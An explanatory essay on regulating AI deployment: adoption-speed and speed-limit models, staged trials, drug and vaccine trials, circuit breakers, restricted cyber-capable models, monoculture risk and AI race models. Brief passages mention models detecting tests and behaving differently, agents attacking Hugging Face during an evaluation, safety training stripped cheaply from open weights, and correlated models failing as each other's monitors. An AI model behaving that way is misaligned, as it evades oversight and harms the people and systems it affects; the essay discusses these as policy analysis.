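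An industry should switch to the technology once its gain that year exceeds μ × λ × η × its lifetime loss if it gets stuck. Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology causes its disaster, and η is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%, so the gain must at first exceed 0.5% of the lifetime loss. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8%, and after 40 it falls to 3%.

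With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. In this model, a better technology should be rolled out more slowly because the damage grows with its power, while a short delay loses little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should be rolled out faster.

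These long delays depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting in the first years. If the technology is dangerous, the danger also takes 20 years on average to become apparent. If it took two years, μ would fall to 3% in four years instead of 40. Acemoglu and Lensman present their example as an illustration and say the true values are very uncertain.

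Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, got a different answer by assuming instead that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of people using the technology. Nobody learns anything while it stays in the laboratory. If society can reverse the release, it should often roll out the technology faster than it would with no prospect of learning about harms. With the benefits and costs in the table, a release from which people learned nothing would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If they could learn from it and withdraw the technology after a year, it would be worthwhile up to a 40% chance of harm.

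When a release is irreversible, Gans advises someone who expects the technology to be beneficial to hold back a little, in case early results are bad. Someone who expects it to be harmful may still want a small release, because otherwise nobody would learn whether it is. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommended small experiments instead of a pause in development.

Gans has a good argument that laboratory tests miss some harms. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot answers homework questions correctly, but not how a generation of students will study once they all have one. But he was mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which a society can notice and respond to. Deploying a system to learn what harm it does is much less attractive when the first harm could be a pandemic.

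In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles proposed that a regulator either approve an AI system immediately or require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it. Taxing companies for the harm they cause would work if companies and regulators agreed about the risks. But an over-optimistic company expects to pay little tax and releases too much. The regulator can't correct for this, because it doesn't know what the company believes. A compulsory trial doesn't depend on the company's beliefs, but the regulator must be able to withdraw the system afterwards.

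### A cap that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which at the start. On each date, a company chooses how far to scale the technology up, and can never scale it back down. The company may learn from greater scale, from the passage of time, or from the two together, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for several years.

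The company always knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks because it bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the gains. In the example above, a company that bore only a third of the harm would expect 1.2 units from releasing the irreversible technology at once and 0.84 from the trial, so it would choose the full release even though society does better with the trial.

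Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale on each date and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, using only what it knows. The company may not exceed the cap, and it pays no tax while it stays below it. In the example, if people learn only from use, the cap is 10% in the first year, then rises to 100% if the trial goes well and stays at 10% if it doesn't.

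Their first theorem is that no other policy gives society a better worst-case outcome than the adaptive limit. The regulator judges policies by their worst case because it doesn't know what the company will learn or how far the company's interests differ from society's. In the worst case, the adaptive limit does as well as direct control by the regulator.

The proof is easy if the company knows nothing extra, because no policy can then beat direct control. The harder part is showing that a company with extra knowledge never makes society worse off by going slower than the cap. In the example, a company looking only one year ahead would release the technology if the chance of a benefit were above 50%, while society would want at least 75%. Any news bad enough to stop the company would therefore make society want to stop too.

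The second theorem is about whether the regulator would keep to its policy, since a government might announce a strict limit and then relax it once the product became popular. Among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible scales. At every point, any alternative that did better in some cases would do worse in others. The government therefore doesn't need to bind its successors.

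The results also hold when people use the delay to build defences. In that version, a harmful technology can become beneficial while the company waits, but this takes longer at larger scales because widespread harms are harder to repair.

Both theorems assume that the regulator can see how far the technology has spread and can enforce the cap. They also assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator, which might not be true if an intelligence agency discovered a misuse first. The model has only one company, so it can't show what happens when a competitor ignores the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. A regulator that badly underestimated the danger would set it too high, and nothing in the theorems prevents that.

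### How many users it takes to find a fault

The example assumes that the 10% trial always reveals the truth, but real trials often miss faults. If a fault strikes each user independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n users encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that strikes one user in 10,000, that chance is about 10% in a trial with 1,000 users and about 63% in a trial with 10,000. A company needs about 30,000 users to be 95% sure of seeing the fault at least once.

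| Fault strikes | 1,000 users | 10,000 users | 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user in 100 | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 user in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 user in 10 million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10% |

A staged release is very good at finding common faults. But a trial with a million users would probably miss a fault that affects one user in 10 million, and that fault would affect about 100 people if a billion used the system.

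Guerreiro and colleagues assume that small trials are more informative than this. In their model, the chance that a trial with n users reveals the problem is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users needed for certainty and α is less than 1. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, a trial with 1,000 users has a 32% chance of revealing the problem. This assumption may be reasonable for problems that affect many users slightly, but it is too optimistic for rare faults.

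A bigger problem for tail risk is that the first sign of a fault may be the catastrophe itself. If each occurrence harms one user, the company can stop after a few and prevent the rest, but if one occurrence is enough to start an epidemic, the trial gives no useful warning unless milder signs come first. In that case, a slow release still lowers the chance of a catastrophe during the trial. But if the company learns nothing and eventually reaches the same number of users, it has mostly delayed both the danger and the benefits.

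Some faults also don't affect users independently. A thousand carefully chosen customers may include no criminals, so a trial with them reveals little about deliberate misuse. Other problems appear only when millions of copies interact.

### What drug trials find and miss

Drug companies have used staged testing for decades. They usually give a new drug to fewer than 100 people in the first phase, up to several hundred in the second, and a few hundred to a few thousand in the third. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, a third of those pass the second, and 25 to 30% of those pass the third, so only six or seven of every 100 drugs that begin testing get through all three. Many drugs fail because they don't work, but the trials also keep harmful drugs away from most patients.

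The interval between volunteers in a drug trial can matter as much as their number. In 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. Within 90 minutes all six were having a violent immune reaction, and they ended up in intensive care. Waiting a day after the first man could have spared the other five. European regulators now advise slowing such trials by leaving time between the first volunteers.

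Staged trials can miss a rare harm, as happened with RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea. Before American regulators licensed it in 1998, researchers had given it to 10,054 infants. Five of them developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of the 4,633 infants in the comparison groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doctors then gave about 1.5 million doses in less than a year, before reports of blockages led health officials to suspend the vaccine. Later studies put the risk at around one extra case per 10,000 infants.

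The trials had roughly a 63% chance of including at least one blockage caused by the vaccine, but the researchers couldn't have recognised it, because a few unvaccinated infants have the same blockage. For the next two rotavirus vaccines, manufacturers ran trials of more than 60,000 infants each. Regulators could ask for this because a larger trial was possible and each case harmed one child, but nobody can run a larger trial to measure the risk of a global catastrophe.

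AI developers also face a problem that drug developers don't. As Kaplan noted, a capable model may detect that it is being tested, and it could then behave differently.

### Trading halts and the rush to the limit

Some limits take effect only when things are already going wrong. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which stop trading when prices fall too far, to give investors time to think. In January 2016, China introduced one that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main share index moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. On 7 January, the market reached the 7% threshold and closed within 29 minutes of opening. The authorities suspended the rule after four days.

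The rule may have encouraged the selling it was meant to stop. CISI's *Circuit breakers* explains that once the market had fallen by 4%, investors had a reason to sell immediately, in case a halt left them holding shares they no longer wanted. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become much more volatile as the market approaches a halt, making the halt more likely. The paper's evidence from real markets supports the model's predictions, but it also finds that circuit breakers can make investors better or worse off overall.

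Researchers disagree about the effect of China's circuit breakers. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* used intraday prices and found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The halts occurred on only two days, when the market was already falling, so the effect of the rule is hard to separate from that of the panic.

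The thresholds may have been part of the problem. In the United States, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders*, trading stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% and again after 13%, and ends for the day only after 20%. The first halt took effect on four days in March 2020, and the market never reached the second threshold. The wider gaps between thresholds gave investors less reason to fear that a short halt would soon be followed by a closure for the day.

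A limit on AI releases could cause a similar rush. If a government announced a ban on publishing powerful open-weight models after a certain date, developers might publish early and users might download every model they could. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap is less vulnerable because it applies from the beginning. A company can expand only up to the current cap, whereas Chinese investors could sell as much as they liked until trading stopped.

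### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous; the result fits both explanations equally well. Two researchers also published their own replica of the full model in August, so the delay was in effect shorter than OpenAI had planned.

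Each of those releases was irreversible. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor them, update its safeguards or withdraw it. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can cut off a customer or switch the model off. It can't undo what customers have already done with the model, but this kind of release is much closer to the reversible case in the table.

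Toh and Jain propose basing access to a model on how dangerous it is. Anyone could download weak models for learning, researchers would have to register for stronger ones, and only approved organisations could use the most capable models, under supervision. The proposal has no measured results yet, and regulators would have to decide which models belong in which tier.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In September, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to many customers, but the public version refused advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI's restriction fails if someone finds a way around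 the refusals.

Guerreiro and colleagues describe Project Glasswing as the kind of limited trial that their model recommends. But its participants were trusted defenders, so the trial was unlikely to show how criminals would misuse the AI system. The programme's main benefit was that it gave the defenders time.

Some of them used that time to fix flaws. Mozilla said it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model found in its Firefox browser. But repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. When Anthropic announced the programme, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Users also have to install each repair, and some hospitals and factories run old software that nobody updates.

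*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes other ways to use the time. People can make a harmful use harder to attempt, stop an attempt from succeeding, or limit the damage afterwards. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, a company can hide its employees' contact details, train them to recognise suspicious messages, and let very few of them see its most sensitive files. These measures remain useful after the restriction ends and protect against models from any developer.

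### How long a restriction lasts

A company that restricts an AI ability can keep it out of general reach only until someone else offers it, and the falling cost of training shortens that time. Bernardi and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

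The best measure of this period for the public is the lag between leading models and open-weight ones. Epoch AI estimates a lag of about four months in general, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks. On these estimates, open-weight models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview could appear between August and November 2026. For Astra's full cyber abilities, the period would end between January and April 2027.

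These are rough estimates, because an average lag may not apply to a single unusual ability. The lag could be longer for a restricted model, since other developers can't train models on its answers. But it could be shorter in practice if a competitor sold the same ability without restrictions, or if someone stole the model.

If defenders repaired half of the remaining flaws in important software every two months, they would have repaired 75% after four months and 91% after seven. This would greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, and so the average loss, but it would reduce tail risk much less if an attacker needed only one unrepaired flaw to shut down a power grid. Defenders who know they have only four months should therefore begin with the systems whose failure would be catastrophic, even if other flaws are easier to fix.

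A few months can be enough to patch a browser, but building vaccine factories or replacing a water network's control systems takes years. When defences take that long, restricting a release helps only if developers also slow model development, or if governments can stop others from publishing equivalent models.

### Harm before release

Several of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were still training or testing their models. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Limiting how many customers may use a model does not prevent such incidents, because the model can act on the outside world before it has any customers.

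A month before that attack, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight. Their theory avoids the gap in release rules, because the scale it caps can include development as well as deployment. To apply it this way, a regulator would have to count the copies of a model that a company runs internally, and limit what those copies can reach, from the first training run onwards.

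## When many users depend on the same few systems

A slow rollout limits how many people a new fault can reach. But once a product is in general use, all its users share its remaining faults, and one mistake by the supplier can disrupt hospitals, banks and airlines at the same time. This uniformity is called a monoculture, after planting one crop over a large area. A concentration cap would spread users over more suppliers, but it lowers the chance of a very large loss only if the suppliers' products don't all fail together.

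### What users can share

Suppose ten companies sell AI systems that check prescriptions, and each serves a tenth of a country's hospitals. None exceeds a concentration cap of 10%. But five built their products on the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, and eight rent computers from the same cloud provider. A fault in one company's own software affects 10% of hospitals, a fault in the shared model affects 50%, and a failure at the cloud provider affects 80%. If all ten companies trained their systems on similar text, a drug interaction missing from that text could harm patients in every hospital.

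As with the ten chemical plants that share a flaw, adding suppliers can't remove the danger they share. If each system has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year, and half of that chance comes from causes common to all of them, tightening the cap from 50% to 10% barely changes the chance that every hospital loses its system at once, which stays at about 0.5% a year. A regulator can't tell from market shares alone how much of the danger is shared.

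### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the computer. The company often sends Falcon small data files that describe new methods of attack. In its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), CrowdStrike traced the crash of July 2024 to a mismatch between Falcon and one type of data file. Files of this type, introduced that February, could refer to 21 pieces of information about what a computer was doing, but Falcon supplied only 20. The early files accepted any value in the 21st place, so Falcon never tried to read it. On 19 July, the company sent a file that required a particular value there. Falcon tried to read the missing item, and the computers crashed.

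CrowdStrike had a separate program to catch faulty files, but its engineers had built it on the same assumption of 21 inputs, so the faulty file passed. Like the second seal in Challenger's booster joints, the check was not an independent backup.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike told customers in *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) that Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. Windows computers that came online after the withdrawal were also unaffected.

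Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike crash affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, so only a very strict cap on CrowdStrike's share of Windows computers would have made a difference. The disruption was severe because so many airlines, hospitals and banks used its software. A useful cap would have had to apply within each critical industry, and even then a hospital would have suffered if its own supplier failed.

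CrowdStrike instead changed how it releases these files. It now tries each one on a small group of computers, then sends it to successively larger groups, pausing between groups to check for problems. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. If the first group had contained 1% of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike could have done this without losing customers. The drawback is that later groups wait longer for protection against new attacks.

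Staggered releases work less well against a fault that stays hidden. The flaw in Falcon itself had been on customers' computers since February, and several earlier files had reached them without causing trouble. A gradual release of that version of Falcon would probably not have exposed the flaw, because the July file was needed to trigger it.

### The 1970 corn blight

To produce hybrid corn seed, American companies once paid workers to remove the pollen-producing tassels from one of the parent plants. In the 1960s, many switched to plants with Texas cytoplasm, a genetic trait that keeps them from producing working pollen. By 1970, an estimated 85 to 90% of the country's corn had it, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*. When the companies adopted the trait, nobody knew that it would also make corn unusually vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf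 blight.

The fungus strain spread from Florida to Minnesota and Ontario between late February and late August. The U.S. corn harvest was about 15% smaller than forecast, partly because of drought, and some fields lost nearly everything. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* describes the fungus multiplying across many varieties of corn. Farmers could have bought different hybrids from different companies and still planted corn with the same weakness, so a limit on each seed company's market share would have done little to prevent the losses.

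For the same reason, the National Academies warn against measuring diversity by the number of varieties on sale. Companies can sell very similar plants under different names, and many varieties share ancestors. A better assessment would combine the area planted with each major variety, the genes these varieties rely on for resistance, and changes in the pests that attack them. Information about the genes is the hardest to get, and private seed companies often keep their breeding records secret. A regulator judging how alike AI models are would face much the same difficulty, because developers keep their data and training methods secret.

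Plant scientists still disagree about whether the industry was to blame. Balint-Kurti and Pataky argue in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* that the outbreak was an unlucky result of a useful innovation rather than a grievous error. Pataky notes elsewhere that each change that made the crop so uniform had solved a specific production problem. This account makes the seed companies look less careless, but it also suggests that sensible decisions can add up to uniformity. A rule requiring some seed without the new trait could have helped in 1970, while a rule against known weaknesses would not have.

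Diversity does not always reduce the harvest. The National Academies cite experiments in which planting a mixture of varieties slowed the spread of disease and yielded at least as much as planting each variety separately. However, mixed grain can cause problems for food processors, so farmers may need some encouragement to grow it.

### How similar language models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. This excludes the agreement that comes from both models being right.

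| Set of answers | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models (Hugging Face) | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models (Helm) | 60% | 33% |

When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, but on Helm this added only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. Kim and colleagues estimate that two Helm models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer about 74% of the time when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, did so in 99.9% of such cases, although neither company had publicly stated any connection. A user who buys the best models from two rival companies may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

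Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people who had never met would also make the same mistakes. Both leaderboards also use questions from a test called MMLU, whose answer key contains some errors. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer are counted as sharing a mistake, and this probably happens more often with accurate models. These errors may be part of the reason that more accurate models appear to agree more often.

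The researchers also simulated employers who use language models to choose which applicants to interview. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Five or six employers choosing applicants at random would leave about the same share without an interview. Some employers would have used the same model by chance, and some applicants may have deserved to be rejected everywhere, so shared error explains only part of the difference.

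Models that make similar mistakes are also worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An AI developer that uses one model to monitor another could have the same problem as CrowdStrike, whose checking program shared the fault it was supposed to catch.

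The study includes no models from 2026, and mistakes on multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence about whether models would misbehave together in more dangerous situations. Even so, its results make it unsafe to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

### Bank size and banking crises

American law already limits concentration in banking. Under the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, regulators generally cannot approve an interstate merger that would give one bank more than 10% of the country's deposits. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a similar 10% limit on a company's share of the financial industry's liabilities. Neither law prevents a bank from passing 10% by attracting more customers, and both make exceptions for the purchase of a failing bank. In 2023, regulators let JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, buy First Republic when it failed, even though JPMorgan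 already held more than 10% of deposits.

Spreading deposits over more banks may not make a crisis less likely. In *Bank Concentration and Crises*, Beck, Demirguc-Kunt and Levine studied 70 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that those with more concentrated banking systems had fewer systemic crises. Countries with fewer restrictions on competition between banks also had fewer crises, so weak competition probably doesn't explain why the concentrated systems were safer. In *Bank Concentration and Fragility* (2005), the same economists suggested that banks in concentrated systems tend to be larger and to spread their risks better.

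Suppose two banks each lend in a different region, and each region independently has a 10% chance each year of a slump that would bankrupt a bank lending only there. Both banks fail in 1% of years, and at least one fails in 19%. If they merge, a slump in one region affects only half of the new bank's loans. If the merged bank has enough capital to absorb that loss, it fails in 1% of years. If it doesn't, it fails in 19%, and each failure leaves both regions without their bank. Whether the merger makes it more likely that both regions lose their banks at once therefore depends on how much capital the merged bank holds, which a limit on market share doesn't control.

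Many small banks failed together during the Great Depression. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. State laws had limited many of them to a single office, which left them dependent on the local economy. Canada had a few banks with branches across the country, and none of them failed.

Later studies contradict the finding on concentration. *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?* (Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe, 2009) examined 45 countries and found that crises were more likely where banking was more concentrated, after accounting for how competitive the banks were. *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2006) found that individual banks were more likely to fail in more concentrated markets. The studies used different countries, periods and measures of risk, and countries with concentrated banking also differ in other ways, such as their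 size and laws. Beck and colleagues' data also end a decade before the 2008 crisis. This evidence is too mixed to support a general rule about whether smaller or larger market shares make a system safer.

### What financial authorities propose

Banks depend on each other and, increasingly, on a few technology companies. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, examined this in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It cited British surveys in which outside suppliers had implemented 33% of financial firms' AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers firms named, up from 18%. The top three cloud providers accounted for about three quarters of cloud use. However, firms considered only about 16% of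 the uses implemented by outside suppliers highly important to their business.

The FSB suggested that authorities collect information on which AI services are critical to banks, how concentrated their suppliers are, and how easily a bank could replace one. Authorities could measure ease of replacement by, for example, how much switching costs and how long it takes. The FSB did not propose a cap on suppliers' market shares. In a survey answered by authorities in 19 jurisdictions, it found little sign that they were examining in depth whether banks could replace their AI services. Few were collecting data on whether AI was causing firms to make similar decisions in financial markets.

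In a November 2025 presentation, Sibel Oezcan of the FSB's secretariat said that existing rules addressed many of the vulnerabilities but that authorities lacked data (Oezcan, 2025). The European Union went beyond monitoring that month, when its financial supervisors designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and others as critical suppliers, which puts them under direct oversight. In January 2026, the British parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system and urged the government to use its own powers to designate critical suppliers. These measures would improve supervision and preparation without limiting a supplier's size.

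Being able to switch suppliers protects a bank when one goes offline, provided the others have room for more customers. If a supplier with 40% of the market fails, the remaining suppliers need enough spare computers to serve two thirds more customers. A bank can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which the FSB notes can reduce dependence on a supplier. But if many banks run the same model, they can still make the same bad decision at the same time. A stress test would have to cover both problems, by removing a supplier in one exercise and giving every bank the same wrong answer in another.

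### When a large supplier is safer

Large suppliers can spend more on security, and the FSB accepts that they can make banks more resilient. It also warns that having too many suppliers may make a bank's systems too complicated to manage. Three companies may be easier for supervisors to inspect than 300. But NBER's *Bank Concentration and Crises*, a summary of the banking study, notes that size and complexity can make a company harder to oversee, and that a company considered too big to fail may take greater risks because it expects a rescue.

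The more alike the smaller suppliers are, the less a large supplier has to improve on their safety to make a total failure no more likely. If ten suppliers failed as often as the ten chemical plants, and one tenth of their faults came from shared causes, a single supplier serving everyone would have to be ten times as safe as each of them. If half of their faults came from shared causes, it would have to be only twice as safe.

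A large supplier can also reduce the average loss while increasing the tail risk. If it is twice as safe as each of the ten small suppliers, its users suffer half as many faults on average. But if only one tenth of the small suppliers' faults affect all ten at once, everyone is five times as likely to lose service at the same time with the large supplier. A hospital would still reasonably choose the safer supplier, because it doesn't bear the extra harm caused when every other hospital fails on the same day. This is the best argument for letting a regulator limit concentration even when each customer has chosen well.

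Nobody knows whether large AI suppliers are two or ten times as safe as small ones. CrowdStrike had specialised in security for years and still crashed its customers' computers with a simple counting error. A large supplier is also a more attractive target, since an attacker who gets into its systems may reach all its customers. How the number of companies affects racing and the concentration of power is a separate question.

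### Outages and permanent losses

Most of the damage from the CrowdStrike update was temporary. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were back online within five days. About 99% were back within ten days, and the remaining gap was within the normal weekly variation. After the corn blight, American farmers had record yields in 1971. Bauer thought the weather was the main reason the disease did less harm that year, but farmers had also planted more resistant seed than expected.

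In both cases, a working replacement was available. CrowdStrike could send out a good version of the file, and seed companies still had corn without the Texas trait. Farmers also replant corn every year, so they could replace the vulnerable plants quickly.

A fungus from abroad virtually destroyed the American chestnut, and the species did not recover. The trees were genetically diverse but shared a weakness to the fungus. The National Academies describe such cases as unusual. Even so, the chestnut is a reason not to treat variety as protection in itself, because the trees differed in many ways that had nothing to do with resisting the disease.

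An AI outage would usually resemble the CrowdStrike crash. The supplier could restore an earlier version of the model while its customers worked without it. Recovery becomes harder if the earlier version has the same fault, or if the customers have forgotten how to do the work themselves. A hospital that keeps paper procedures but hasn't practised them for ten years may not have a usable backup. Regulators could test the backup by requiring the hospital to work without its AI supplier for a day each year.

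A shared fault would be much more dangerous if it made AI systems act against people's interests than if it made them stop working. Systems from several companies might control power grids, move money and write each other's software. If similar training had taught them all to pursue a goal nobody intended, they might start misbehaving in the same new situation, and the systems meant to stop them might have the same fault. No one has seen a failure like this, and the study of multiple-choice answers is only weak evidence that it could happen.

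Backup capacity is useful only if people can still switch to it before the harm occurs. A replacement system that is ready an hour later is no help with an irreversible decision, such as launching a nuclear weapon. A person or a differently built system would have to be able to block that decision before anyone carried it out.

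## Whether fewer or more developers is safer

A concentration cap on developers would spread frontier AI across more companies. That could make a catastrophe more likely, because each extra company could make a fatal mistake, and a company with more rivals may take less care. But when there are fewer developers, each one holds more power, and fewer outsiders can notice its mistakes or stop it from abusing its position.

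Suppose each developer has a 2% chance per year of permanently losing control of a model. As with the pathogen laboratories, the chance of at least one such failure rises with the number of developers, from 2% a year with one to 9.6% with five. If competition also doubles each developer's own risk, the chance with five is about 18%. Several researchers have modelled why competition would make developers less careful, and their results depend heavily on their assumptions about the race.

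### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does. The teams feel enmity e towards each other, which ranges from 0 if they don't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

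A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). The chance of a disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Adding teams raises the risk because each team is then less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

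This table gives the chance of a disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams can also make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of a disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only the weaker teams take risks in this case, and with five teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues considered this an exception and recommended encouraging teams to merge.

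In their model, only one team finishes its AI, so only that team's safety matters, and five teams have no more chances to cause an accident than two. Having more teams adds danger only because teams cut corners on safety. If the losers could finish later and cause their own disasters, having many teams would be more dangerous than the table shows. The model also leaves out safety research that rivals could do together, which a race would make harder, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out.

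### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are divided among more companies, more of the total goes into speed and less into safety. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

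In the model, each company expects to gain from achieving AGI if the number of companies is below a critical market size. Above that size, the companies still race, even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

A company can reasonably join such a race because staying out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. Suppose it gains 100 units if it builds AGI safely before anyone else, loses 200 in a catastrophe no matter who causes it, and gains nothing if a rival succeeds safely. If the chance of catastrophe is 40%, winning is worth −20 on average, and staying out while a rival builds AGI is worth −80. A company with an even chance of winning expects −50 if it joins, which is better than −80. It would still join if its entry raised the chance of catastrophe to 50%, because it would then expect −75.

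*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the same trap in a model of when to release AGI. Rivals release it too early, when the expected value of release is negative. The resulting harm is greater the more damaging a catastrophe would be, and it shrinks only as safety research nears completion.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving companies more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it increases or reduces danger depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. In a market with few companies, more resources may let each one do more safety work, so a limit on compute could do harm. Dziuda therefore suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, according to UChicago Harris (2026). The model doesn't establish whether today's market is above or below the critical size, because that size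 depends on the unknown costs and benefits of AGI.

The result about fragmentation depends on total resources staying the same. In practice, a new company often brings new investors and chips, and some of the added money may pay for safety research that would not otherwise happen, while some may pay for faster development.

### Gan's contest between three companies

Gan gives each company its own compute instead of a share of a fixed pool, and adds a commercial prize to his hazard equation. Each company chooses how much compute to spend on capability research. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning the prize. With three companies, each wins a third of the time if all finish together, but one that finishes a year before the other two wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the final value of all of them.

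A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. The reduction in cumulative hazard that it demands is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the strength of the contest (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (one half). Three racing companies each demand a reduction of about 0.083. Impatience accounts for 0.0075 of this, which is three times the discount rate because each company considers only a third of the hazard it causes. The prize accounts for the other 0.075. Under a common rule that maximised the companies' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because no company could get ahead of another.

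| | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 | 75% |
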